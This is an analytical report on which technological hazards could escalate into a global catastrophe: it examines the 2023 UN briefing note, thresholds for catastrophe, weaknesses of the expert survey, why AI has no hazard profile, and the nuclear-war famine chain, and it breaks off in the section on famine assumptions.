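# Technological hazards that can escalate into global catastrophe, and where advanced AI belongs among them

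## Hazards, escalation and the threshold for a global catastrophe

Technological hazards arise from technology, industry or infrastructure. Examples include chemical spills, blackouts, dam failures, malware and nuclear weapons. Most of the harm from such hazards has so far been local or regional, but a few of them could in principle spread until they harm people all over the world. Researchers call the risk of events on that scale global catastrophic risk. Its extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible worldwide collapse of society.

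The few hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe are hard to identify because the worst cases have not happened. In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the International Science Council and two research groups tried to identify them, considering both natural and technological hazards. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, their briefing note (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), lists ten hazards chosen from a UN reference list of 302. Four of the ten are technological. The list does not include artificial intelligence (AI), which the note treats separately as a "transformative process" that could make other hazards worse.

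### From a power cut to a catastrophe

Stauffer and colleagues build on three terms from disaster research. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure refers to the people, infrastructure and other assets that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability refers to the conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm.

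When a power cut hits a city on a winter night, the cut itself is the hazard. The exposure is everyone and everything on the dead circuits, including the hospital, the water pumps and a man at home on an electric ventilator. The vulnerability depends on details such as whether the ventilator has a battery and whether the hospital has tested its generator this year. The same six-hour cut may be a nuisance in one street and fatal in the next. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on worst-case climate change, counts the response as a fourth ingredient of risk. In this example, a crew that reconnects the city too fast can bring the grid down again.

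If a power cut lasts for days, mobile phone masts run out of battery and filling stations cannot pump fuel. Hospital generators then run dry, and line repair crews can neither call each other nor drive. This is a cascade, a sequence in which the failure of one system causes others to fail. Escalation potential is a hazard's capacity to keep growing until it causes a global catastrophe, given sufficient exposure and vulnerability.

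Most cascades stop well short of global catastrophe, usually because a regional disaster leaves other regions intact and able to help, as Baum (2018) points out in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*. A neighbouring city can send engineers and spare transformers, for example. But the trade links that bring help can also spread failure. Baum notes that with just-in-time supply chains, one broken link can cause failures around the world. To escalate globally, a hazard must spread faster than help arrives or hit the helpers as well.

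Vulnerability can contribute as much to a global catastrophe as the hazard does. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a literature review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned as groundwork for the briefing note, describes a 2018 proposal by Liu and colleagues. Liu's group started from the standard formula, risk = hazard × vulnerability, and argued that an extreme value of either factor could make the risk existential. On that view, a moderate hazard could cause the same harm in a world with no spare capacity that only an extreme hazard could cause in a robust one. A list of hazards alone is therefore incomplete, as Stauffer and colleagues accept. They start from hazards because most research on global catastrophes does, and because naming a hazard helps analysts work out which exposures and vulnerabilities to look for.

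### Who wanted the classification

UN agencies need this kind of classification to decide what their disaster programmes should cover. National planners may have a legal duty to make one. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The published assessment (RAND, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI regulators also need a threshold, because a law against catastrophic harm has to define how much harm is catastrophic. The thresholds in AI laws are far lower than the ones that follow here.

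The 2023 briefing note responds to a request from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, he called for an effort to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face".

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which governments adopted in March 2015 and which runs until 2030, already covers technological hazards, but the people who carry it out have mostly dealt with natural ones. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit in Geneva, analysed the text of the national reports that governments submitted to the framework's midterm review and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. At a UN meeting on the review in May 2023, Duncan Cass-Beggs, who formerly led strategic foresight at the OECD, said that no part of government or the UN system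 was obviously responsible for AI risk, and that the departments that know most about AI usually have the job of promoting it.

By then the Simon Institute had written *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (UNDRR, 2023), a thematic study that UNDRR had requested for the review. It covers biotechnology and AI and sets out 30 strategies for governing them. It argues that the risks of new technologies used to be small next to their benefits but no longer are, because technology now changes faster than the institutions that manage its risks. The briefing note, which Stauffer and colleagues published on 14 September 2023, extended the question from these two technologies to the whole UN list of hazards. The partners were UNDRR, the International Science Council, the Simon Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge.

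The Simon Institute also paid for the note's literature review and expert survey, and two of the note's seven authors worked there. The same organisation had therefore pressed for the topic, written the earlier study and funded much of the evidence. That is a reason to look closely at the choices behind the results, starting with the definition of a global catastrophe, though it does not make the results wrong.

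### Four definitions

The oldest of the common definitions comes from the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. According to the book's web page, an event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, is not a global catastrophe. An event that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, is one, even if some region escapes. Bostrom and Ćirković saw no need to fix a cut-off between the two. Later writers mostly dropped the lower threshold. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, already took the definition to be at least about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion.

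This definition has two advantages. It counts economic damage as well as deaths, which matters for hazards such as a long failure of electricity or communications, where that damage might come first and be easier to measure. Events that meet the definition have also happened before, so analysts can study them. Its weakness is that the death threshold stays fixed while the world's population changes. Ten million people are about 0.12% of the 8.2 billion now alive, a far smaller share than in the fourteenth century.

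Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, used a share of the population instead. They defined a global catastrophe as an event or process that would kill about a tenth of humanity "or have a comparable impact" (as quoted by ScienceAlert). A tenth is 820 million people today, and the figure grows with the population. The threshold is easy to remember, and most of the field has adopted it, which gives researchers a shared definition. Sundaram and Mani call it arbitrary and a kind of shorthand, and Stauffer and colleagues, who adopt it, say much the same.

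Stauffer and colleagues also change the second half, so that a global catastrophe could kill at least 10% of the population "or" alter the future course of humanity, with recovery still possible in either case. Almost any large historical change could meet the criterion about humanity's course, so in practice the 10% threshold determines what counts. The part about recovery is questionable, because Baum reports that a 2018 study, of which he was the lead author, found no empirical support for the common assumption that civilization would fully recover from a catastrophe short of extinction.

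Kemp and colleagues set the threshold at the loss of 25% of the population, which is 2.05 billion people today, and require that the event also severely disrupt global critical systems, such as the food supply, within years or decades. They keep the 10% figure, with the same condition about critical systems, for a lesser category that they call global decimation. They mean the two levels to separate a loss that has happened before from one that has not. They too describe the numbers as partly arbitrary, and as rules of thumb more than hard boundaries. The main strength of their definition is the added condition, because it ties the death toll to the mechanism that would make the deaths spread and keep other countries from helping. The definition also includes a loose time limit.

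*Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) defines a global catastrophe as the crossing of a large and damaging threshold in the human system, and sets no minimum death toll. The idea comes from research on resilience, the capacity of a system to take a disturbance and remain in the same general state. An event that exceeds the resilience of world civilization pushes it into a different and worse state, and counts as a global catastrophe whether 3% or 30% of people die.

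Of the four, this definition comes closest to what people fear, and Sundaram and Mani judge it more meaningful than the definition with 10 million deaths, but nobody knows where the threshold lies. Past collapses, such as those of the Akkadian Empire, Old Kingdom Egypt and the Maya, were only regional, and none of these societies had a population, technology or worldwide networks comparable to today's. Baum argues that those features make modern civilization tougher in some ways and more fragile in others, so it is unclear whether the old cases make it look too fragile or too tough. Biological survival is a much lower bar, and using it instead wouldn't remove the uncertainty, since estimates of the smallest human population likely to last for many generations range from 150 to 40,000.

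Baum and Handoh treat the position of the threshold as a probability distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner thinks civilization would collapse at some loss between 5% and 25% of the population, with every value in that range equally likely. An event that kills 10% then has a (10 − 5)/(25 − 5) = 25% chance of crossing the threshold, and one that kills 20% has a 75% chance. The aim of policy is then to lower the chance of crossing. This reasoning is sound, but at present the planner has to set the range by judgement.

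### Three past pandemics against the thresholds

Pandemics are the best test available, because they have killed on the right scale and historians have at least rough counts.

Sundaram and Mani put COVID-19 deaths at 7 million, with upper estimates as high as 20 million. The upper estimates exceed the threshold of 10 million, but 7 million falls in the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left unclassified. The highest estimate for the 1918 influenza is 100 million deaths, or 5.4% of the people then alive.

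Estimates of the Black Death's global toll differ widely. Sebastian Farquhar, a co-author of the 2016 report, wrote in HuffPost that it may have killed about one in six people on earth, and he gave the same figure for the sixth-century Plague of Justinian. Sundaram and Mani give estimates of more than 50% of the global population. The higher figure looks like one for Europe, since the plague never reached the Americas and historians commonly put the European loss at between a third and a half, or somewhat more. If half of humanity had died, a 25% loss would have a precedent, and Kemp and colleagues would lose their reason for choosing that threshold.

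| Threshold | Deaths needed today | COVID-19 (7–20 million deaths) | 1918 influenza (up to 5.4% of humanity) | Black Death (about one in six) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million deaths | 10 million | Met on the high count only | Met | Met |
| 10% of humanity | 820 million | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 25% of humanity, with critical systems disrupted | 2.05 billion | Not met | Not met | Not met |
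| Resilience of world civilization exceeded | No figure | Not met | Not met | Unclear: there was no worldwide civilization in the modern sense |

A slip in the briefing note makes COVID-19 look less than half as close to the 10% threshold as it may have been. Stauffer and colleagues write that a global catastrophe, measured by deaths or by other effects, would exceed COVID-19 by a factor of at least 100. They put the pandemic's toll at 6–20 million deaths and round this to 0.1% of the world's population, and 10% is 100 times that. But 20 million people are 0.24% of 8.2 billion, so with 20 million deaths the factor is 820/20, or 41. With 7 million it is about 117. The factor reaches 100 only if COVID-19 killed no more than 8.2 million people, and an "at least" claim should hold for the highest estimate too. "At least 40 times" would have been right. The original wording does hold for the 25%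 threshold, where the factor is 102 even with 20 million deaths. The slip doesn't change which hazards belong on the list.

If the threshold for a global catastrophe is too low, it includes disasters that existing institutions already deal with. At 10,000 deaths, major earthquakes could qualify. Even a threshold of 10 million deaths gives odd results without a time limit. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.95 million deaths associated with drug-resistant bacteria in 2019. At that rate, antimicrobial resistance would pass 10 million deaths about every two years without escalating at all, and would take about 166 years to reach 820 million, or 10% of the world's population. They acknowledge the missing time frame as a criticism of the 10% definition but do not supply one.

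The US law has a related problem. According to Sundaram and Mani, it covers threats severe enough to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to human civilization. It sets no numerical threshold, and a long national blackout could arguably meet the first criterion.

A threshold that is too high excludes every event in recorded history. The 25% threshold does this, as Kemp and colleagues intended. An analyst who uses it therefore has no past event to check a classification against, and has to rely entirely on models and argument.

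The 10% threshold falls between these two faults. The great plagues meet it, while the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 do not, so it separates cases that most people would want to separate and still has historical examples to check against. It is the most usable of the four for sorting hazards, provided that it comes with a time limit of years to a few decades and that the critical systems in Kemp's definition guide the analysis of how the deaths would occur. Planners should not treat it as a strict cutoff and dismiss a hazard that falls short by about half. An influenza as deadly as the one in 1918 would kill 5.4% of the world's population, or about 440 million people today.

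Technological hazards are also hard to assess, whatever the threshold, because history provides almost none of the evidence that it does for plagues. Outside war, no industrial accident or infrastructure failure has caused anywhere near 10 million deaths. The case for listing a technological hazard therefore has to come from tracing, step by step, how its harm would spread.

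## Drawing up the list of hazards and surveying experts

Stauffer and colleagues took their list of hazards from the Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs), a reference work from UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC). Each profile defines one hazard and describes its causes, its effects and how to manage it. The team then asked experts which of these hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. AI has no profile, so the experts could not vote on it. This largely explains why the 2023 note treats AI separately from its ten hazards.

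### The UN list

The Sendai Framework calls on governments to assess their exposure to "all hazards" but does not list them. In May 2019, UNDRR and the ISC set up a working group, chaired by Virginia Murray, to settle what the phrase means. The group compiled entries from existing glossaries and consulted more than 500 specialists. The resulting *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (UNDRR, 2020) lists 302 hazards. Full profiles of these hazards, written by more than 200 authors, came out in 2021.

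This first edition has 88 biological hazards, 60 meteorological and hydrological, 53 technological, 35 geological, 25 chemical, 24 environmental, 9 extraterrestrial and 8 societal. The technological hazards include nuclear weapons (listed as "nuclear agents"), dam failures, blackouts, malware, road accidents and electronic waste.

The entries differ so much in scope that the share of hazards that can escalate, 10 of 302, means very little. The first edition had four profiles for tsunamis, divided by cause, and one for nuclear weapons. If the working group had merged the tsunami profiles and split nuclear weapons by type, that share would have been higher even though the hazards themselves were the same.

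A hazard was listed only if it could affect a community, its extent in space and time could be measured, and people could act against it both in advance and afterwards. The group also left out combinations and cascades of hazards, "underlying disaster risk drivers (such as climate change)", and complex human activities that cannot be reduced to one or a few hazards.

Leaving out cascades is awkward for a study of escalation, since most technological hazards could reach a global scale only through a cascade. A respondent who goes through the HIPs sees only possible starting points and has to imagine the cascades that might follow.

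The working group did not apply the rule about complex activities very strictly, and some broad subjects are on the list. Biodiversity loss and violence both have profiles, and the people who later revised the violence profile describe it as covering many forms of violence. Climate change has no profile, but sea level rise and heatwaves do.

### What the 2025 revision changed

UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) describes a two-year revision involving 330 authors and reviewers. The current edition lists 281 hazards, while UNDRR's press release *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (June 2025) gives an earlier count of 282. Fifty of the 281 are technological, grouped into six clusters: cyber hazards, construction and structural failure, industrial failure, transport accidents, waste, and radiation.

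The number of technological hazards fell from 53 to 50 because the revisers merged two radiation profiles, replaced ten cyber profiles with seven and added one for tunnel failure (53 − 1 − 3 + 1 = 50). UNDRR and ISC write that there were eight old cyber profiles, but their table of old and new entries lists ten, and only ten gives the right total.

Several of these changes affect the hazards that Stauffer and colleagues had picked two years earlier.

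| Hazard picked in 2023 | Closest profile in the first edition | 2025 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Same name | Kept |
| Deadly pandemics | None of that name; pandemic influenza, COVID-19 and other diseases have their own | Still separate diseases |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Same name, plus one on resistant microorganisms | Merged into one |
| Harmful algal blooms | Same name | Kept |
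| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Nuclear agents | Kept |
| Radiation agents | Same name | Merged with radioactive material |
| Infrastructure disruption | None of that name; closest are "Disrupt", a cyber profile, and critical infrastructure failure | "Disrupt" dissolved, critical infrastructure failure kept |
| Hazards related to the Internet of things | Same name | Dissolved into other cyber profiles |
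| International armed conflict | Same name | Kept |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Same name | Kept |

"Deadly pandemics" and "infrastructure disruption" are not titles in the HIPs, although the 2023 briefing note presents all ten hazards as coming from that list. Someone must have grouped or renamed entries between the survey and the published table, but the note does not explain how. The method matters for the scores, because pooling the answers on several diseases would give pandemics a larger sample than any single profile had.

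UNDRR and ISC say they made the radiation merger because the two descriptions overlapped heavily. They give no reason for dissolving the profile on the Internet of things, the network of everyday and industrial devices that connect to the internet. The nearest thing to an explanation is a general remark by the revision's project manager, Jacot Des Combes (2025), who told a scientific committee in Beijing that some groups of hazards needed reorganising to make them more "future proofed" (*The 2025 Hazard Information Profiles Update*, slides).

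The new cyber cluster consists of malware, data breaches, denial of service, supply chain attacks, social engineering, cyberbullying and the "advanced persistent threat", a long and well-resourced intrusion. Nearly all of these are things people do to each other on purpose. The new cluster drops the old one's profiles for misconfigured software, systems that fail to work together and outages. An analyst classifying a faulty software update now has to look under infrastructure or telecommunications failure. This loss matters for this subject because an accident in a connected system can spread as far as an attack.

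### Why AI still has no profile

Stauffer and colleagues wrote in their 2023 note that the HIPs did not seem to include AI-related hazards and that their findings could inform the next update. The revisers almost certainly knew this, because two of the note's co-authors, Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance of the ISC, went on to lead the revision for their organisations. The revisers also had a group of users whose tasks included reporting missing hazards.

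Yet the 2025 edition has no entry for AI, and UNDRR and ISC give no reason. They mention machine learning only as a tool that could help make the profiles easier for software to use.

The most likely explanation is the old rule excluding risk drivers and complex human activities, which UNDRR and ISC restate in their account of the first edition. This fits Stauffer and colleagues' guess that climate change and AI were missing because each groups many hazards together or is still emerging. The revision's modest scope may also have contributed. *UNDRR/ISC Hazard Information Profiles Review User Survey* (2024), a notice from the research programme Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), called it a "light touch" review, although the revisers still added space debris, marine heatwaves and tunnel failure.

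Two other possibilities are more speculative. First, none of the technological team's eight members came from an AI developer or an AI research institute. They came from the Green Climate Fund, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Environment Programme, the World Health Organization and RINA, an engineering company. Second, the team may have favoured hazards with a long accident record. At least one other team, the chemical one, weighed the size and frequency of past accidents. It gave ammonium nitrate its own profile because of its record of explosions, and it removed the profile for phosphine.

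In June 2026, PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), the UN's web version of the list, still had 281 hazards and no entry for AI. The next chance to add one may be a while off, as Jacot Des Combes said in October 2025 that she expected the next update cycle "in a couple of years". Adding an entry would be easy in practice because the new numbering leaves room in every cluster. UNDRR and ISC also recommend that future reviews look harder for emerging hazards in some categories.

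AI as a whole would probably fail the criteria, because a general-purpose technology has no measurable extent in space and time. Narrower entries could pass, such as the failure of an AI system that controls part of a power grid. That failure has a place and a date, engineers can test the system beforehand, and operators can switch to manual control afterwards.

The gap matters because UNDRR uses the HIPs to standardise hazard names in the Sendai Framework's online monitor and in a system for tracking disaster losses. Some governments also use them for planning. The Maldives matched its local hazard terms to the profiles and used the results in its disaster strategy for 2024–2030. A government recording losses from an AI failure would have to file them under another hazard, such as a blackout, and anyone searching the data later would not find the common cause.

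### The survey, step by step

Work on the 2023 list began with an online consultation on 9 September 2022. Experts from across the hazard types criticised the approach, suggested literature and helped refine the survey.

Stauffer and colleagues then sent the survey to specialists in all eight hazard types, found through expert groups linked to UNDRR. They used 254 responses. They do not say how many people they invited, how many replied or why they excluded some responses, so the response rate is unknown. The respondents worked in government, research, companies, non-governmental organisations and intergovernmental bodies.

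The team asked experts which hazards in the HIPs might escalate to a global catastrophic or existential risk, and by what mechanism. Each hazard's agreement score is the share of experts who said it had escalation potential, out of all who said it did or did not. The team dropped every hazard with fewer than five answers and kept the ten with the highest scores. The table above lists these ten in no particular order.

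Respondents also pointed out that the HIPs did not cover climate change, with the heatwaves and rising seas it causes, or "AI and its capabilities", including misuse and accidents. The final note lists ten hazards plus these two drivers. Experts could comment on the results in a second online consultation on 17 March 2023, but the note does not record whether this changed anything.

The note's table must rank hazards by percentage, as the accompanying text says, although its label, "10 most reported hazards", suggests a count of yes answers. International armed conflict is on the list with only 26 yes answers, while flash floods are not, despite having 38.

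### What small samples hide

A hazard's score is the percentage of people judging it who said that it could escalate. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict said that it could, so it scores 100%. For flash floods, 38 of 77 said so, which gives 49%. Stauffer and colleagues report the counts for only these two hazards.

Even for flash floods, fewer than a third of the 254 respondents gave answers, and for armed conflict about a tenth did. Presumably people answered only about hazards they knew. With 302 hazards to cover, some must have had very few answers, and the minimum was five.

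A percentage from five answers is much less certain than one from 77. The usual way to show this is a confidence interval, and for small samples the version that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well. Suppose that *x* out of *n* people say yes, and write *p* for *x*/*n*. The 95% Wilson interval has the end points

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

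When everyone says yes, *p* is 1 and the lower end simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), or *n*/(*n* + 3.84). For armed conflict that is 26/29.84, or 87%. For a hazard with the minimum of five answers, all yes, it is 5/8.84, or 57%.

| Case | Yes answers | Score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International armed conflict | 26 of 26 | 100% | 87–100% |
| Flash floods | 38 of 77 | 49% | 38–60% |
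| Invented: unanimous, at the minimum | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Invented: two dissenters | 24 of 26 | 92% | 76–98% |

In the two invented cases, the 2023 rule ranks a hazard with 5 of 5 above one with 24 of 26, though the second has clearly better evidence of wide agreement. The interval for 5 of 5 even overlaps with the one for flash floods, on which the respondents split evenly.

Having few answers per hazard is a bigger problem when picking the highest-scoring hazards from a long list. Suppose 70% of all experts would say yes to each of 50 hazards, but only five answer for each one. The chance that all five say yes is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so around eight of the 50 hazards would score 100% by luck. With 26 answers per hazard, the chance that all say yes is about 1 in 10,000.

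The note doesn't give enough information to tell how many of the ten hazards are on the list because of this effect. Armed conflict isn't one of them, and nuclear weapons and pandemics would be on almost anyone's list, but less familiar entries, such as harmful algal blooms and the Internet of things, might be. Publishing the counts and ranking hazards by the lower end of the interval instead of the raw percentage would easily fix both problems. Requiring at least 16 answers per hazard would also guarantee a lower end of at least 80% for any hazard on which the experts were unanimous.

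These intervals are, if anything, too narrow. The formula assumes a random sample of experts, but the respondents were people on UNDRR-linked lists who chose to reply.

### What agreement does not measure

An expert who answers yes is judging only that escalation is possible, not how likely it is, how soon it could happen or how many people would die. Two hazards can therefore both score 100% even if one has a 1 in 100 chance of escalating per century and the other has a 1 in 10 million chance.

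It is unclear whether the respondents had a global catastrophe in mind. Flash floods are sudden and local, and it is very hard to see how they could kill 820 million people, yet 38 of 77 respondents said that they had escalation potential. Some may have been thinking of a flood that sets off a longer chain of failures, since respondents were asked what *could* happen given the right vulnerabilities, and with enough vulnerability almost anything could. Others may have read "escalation" as "getting much worse". Either way, since about half of the respondents said this of flash floods, a high score for another hazard is weaker evidence that it could cause a global catastrophe than it looks.

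The note's descriptions of some of the ten support this reading, because they don't describe the death of a tenth of humanity. Stauffer and colleagues write that algal blooms could become "a major environmental crisis" and that hazards from connected devices could become "significant cybersecurity crises".

Under this score, disagreement also counts as a reason to drop a hazard. Stauffer and colleagues report a lot of disagreement over environmental hazards, and suggest that this may be why respondents named climate change as missing, since it worsens many of those hazards at once. That is plausible, but an even split among specialists can also mean that some know of a route to catastrophe that the others have not considered, which would be a reason to look more closely.

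The results also depend on who answered. Lists of disaster specialists are more likely to include people who know about floods, volcanoes and industrial accidents than people who study advanced AI or engineered pathogens. If specialists mostly judged hazards in their own fields, they may have leaned towards yes, because people often think the problem they work on is serious.

Asteroids show how a well-known hazard can be left off the list. Near-Earth objects recur across the literature, as do climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. A 2023 review by Sepasspour of 31 books and 7 reports found near-Earth objects among the eight most frequently named global catastrophic risks, according to *What could go wrong?*, an online overview of catastrophe lists. The HIPs have profiles for both near-Earth objects and meteorite impacts, but neither made the ten, and it is unclear from the note whether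 they scored badly or just had fewer than five answers. Stauffer and colleagues say that their results align with the literature, which is true for nuclear weapons, pandemics and volcanoes but less so for the rest.

For anyone who has to place AI, the survey's most serious weakness is its fixed list. The 2019 working group had in effect decided that AI was not a candidate, so respondents could raise it only in the comments. As a result, AI has no agreement score, and the note does not give the number of respondents who mentioned it. The comments show that some disaster experts thought AI should be considered. But respondents were not asked whether AI is a hazard or a driver, so the survey cannot support the label "transformative process", which the note's seven authors chose using their own judgement.

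### Other ways to screen

A legislature can set the list. RAND's 2024 assessment, which a US law required, covers only six threats, and all but asteroid and comet impacts also appear in the 2023 note, as hazards or as drivers. With so few threats, analysts can study each in depth, and none is dropped because too few people filled in a form. Officials also have a legal duty to produce the assessment. But lawmakers, or the officials who carry out the law, choose the hazards without a screening step, and one they overlook can stay off the list for years. Infrastructure failure and cyberattack, two of the note's four technological hazards, are not among the six.

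In a structured forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions about exactly defined events with deadlines, such as whether a given cause will, by a certain date, have killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Participants give a probability for each, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. The organisers can include questions that resolve within a year or two to check who forecasts well.

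This design adds the likelihood, severity and time limit that the 2023 survey left out. But skill at forecasting next year's events may not carry over to unprecedented events several decades away, and no one can score those forecasts in time for the scores to be useful. A careful forecast also takes hours, so a tournament cannot cover 302 hazards, and someone still has to decide which questions to ask.

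Neither method is very good at finding hazards that nobody has listed yet. The best design for that is probably a horizon scan, in which participants nominate hazards before they rank them. *What could go wrong?* describes one that Dal Prá and colleagues ran in 2024. They asked 32 scientists for global risks that were getting too little attention, received 96 and cut them to 15 by majority judgement. Three of the 15 explicitly mention AI: its use in nuclear weapons systems, its use in biological arms races, and its effect on people's ability to tell truth from fiction. A fourth is the rapid development of autonomous weapons. The organisers wanted neglected risks, not necessarily the worst ones, and 32 people is a small group. Still, when experts could write their own entries, AI came up several times and in forms specific enough to analyse.

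Large catalogues can also include AI. In a 2024 study covered by the same overview, Tähtinen and colleagues reviewed 1,714 documents and interviewed 54 experts to compile a list of 153 possible crises. "Uncontrolled AI" is one of the 31 technological crises on the list. Their catalogue is closer to the HIPs than to the survey because it does not try to identify which crises could become global.

The HIPs are a good starting point for a planner repeating this exercise because they cover a wide range of hazards, but an open round of nominations should come before any vote. If its question states the death toll and the time limit, a survey can then cut the combined list to perhaps 20 or 30 candidates, which is short enough for forecasters to work on. The planner should also use what respondents write about mechanisms. The 2023 survey asked about these, but the answers don't count toward the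 agreement score.

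## Testing whether a hazard can escalate, with nuclear weapons as the example

A better test than a vote is to write down the chain of events that would lead from the hazard to a global catastrophe, then look for evidence for each link. People who disagree can then argue about a specific link, such as how high smoke rises, and more research may settle the question.

Nuclear war is a good first case because scientists have studied its chain of effects for more than forty years and still disagree about one part of it.

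### Three questions about a chain of events

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, breaks a catastrophe into three parts. An analyst can ask about each one: which critical system fails, how does the harm spread worldwide, and why do people fail to prevent or limit it?

A critical system is one whose failure would threaten human survival or social order. Avin and colleagues include the physical conditions for life, the workings of the human body, ecosystems, and human-built systems such as food supply and health care. A regional failure, such as a bad harvest, falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something spreads it.

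Harm can spread in three ways. Wind and ocean currents carry dust and toxins. Human-built networks, such as air travel and the internet, carry infections and cyberattacks. Replicators, such as viruses and computer worms, copy themselves as they travel, and they spread fastest through human-built networks.

Prevention can fail at any level, from a careless individual to a missing international agreement. A pandemic that starts because a government underfunded animal health checks may spread in the same way and damage the same systems as one that starts with a laboratory leak, but the two need different policies because different people failed to stop them.

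In the paper's asteroid example, people lack the technology to deflect a large asteroid, and its impact raises a dust cloud that spreads around the world. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that food production fails and people cannot replace the lost food.

Avin and colleagues designed these categories to sort scenarios that researchers already took seriously, so applying them alone doesn't rule out any scenario. A test also requires that each link have a known mechanism and that the final harm be large enough, which here means the death of about 10% of humanity within years to a few decades.

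### The ten shared characteristics

Stauffer and colleagues took a different approach in their briefing note, listing ten characteristics shared by the hazards they had selected. Only some of the ten help to explain escalation.

| Characteristic in the 2023 note | What it contributes |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential growth and self-propagation | Explains how the harm spreads |
| Global geographical scope | Explains why no unharmed region is left to help |
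| Severe and rapid cascades across sectors and regions | Explains how one failed system brings down others |
| Bypassing of response and recovery capacity | Explains why nobody stops the harm |
| Erosion of trust and cooperation | Explains why countries don't help each other |
| Irreversible shifts in society and the economy | Describes the result |
| Uncertainty and complexity | Describes what people know about the hazard |
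| Shared ownership between governments | Describes who has to act |
| Technological origins | Describes where the hazard comes from |
| Emerging and development-driven | Describes where the hazard comes from |

A technological origin doesn't distinguish dangerous hazards from the rest, because road accidents also come from technology and volcanoes don't. Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that some hazards on their list don't come from technology. Shared ownership between governments matters a great deal for deciding who should act, but it doesn't make a hazard deadlier.

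Even the characteristics that do explain escalation cannot replace a chain of events showing how a hazard escalates. The West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 grew fast and overwhelmed the response, with more than 28,000 cases and over 11,000 deaths, yet Stauffer and colleagues use it as an example of a hazard with limited escalation potential. Nuclear winter, the long worldwide cooling that could follow a nuclear war, lacks the first characteristic because soot does not reproduce. The note also draws its ten characteristics from hazards already on its list, and it does not report any check of whether the rejected hazards lack them.

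### From detonations to famine

The main chain for nuclear war has six steps: nuclear weapons explode over cities, the cities burn, soot rises into the stratosphere, the soot blocks sunlight and cools the surface, crops fail, and people starve. The answers to the three questions are that the critical system is the food supply, the wind spreads the harm, and prevention fails twice. It fails first when deterrence or diplomacy does not stop the war, perhaps because of mistaken advice from an AI system, and again when countries cannot or will not feed each other.

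The food supply is the weak point in several other catastrophes. In the classification by Avin and colleagues, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars all threaten it by reducing sunlight. They suggest that ways of producing food with little sunlight deserve more attention than someone studying only one of these hazards would give them.

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University estimated the deaths at the end of the chain. It fed six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather to drive models of crops and fisheries. Five of the amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. Weapon size is given in kilotons, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

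| Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of the population studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
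| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The Rutgers team used food and population data for 2010, when the countries it studied had 6.7 billion people, so the 10% threshold is 670 million people. Every war in the table except the smallest exceeds it.

In the model, average temperatures over cropland fall by up to 1.5°C in the smallest war and 14.8°C in the largest. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler in the last ice age than it is now. The cooling peaks within a year or two and lasts more than ten years. Calories from the main crops fall by 7% in the smallest war, by up to half in a war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the largest war.

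### What the famine figures assume

The figures in the table are for a scenario in which all international food trade stops, people have eaten all stored food by the second year, and people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. Within each country in this scenario, as many people as possible get 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing.

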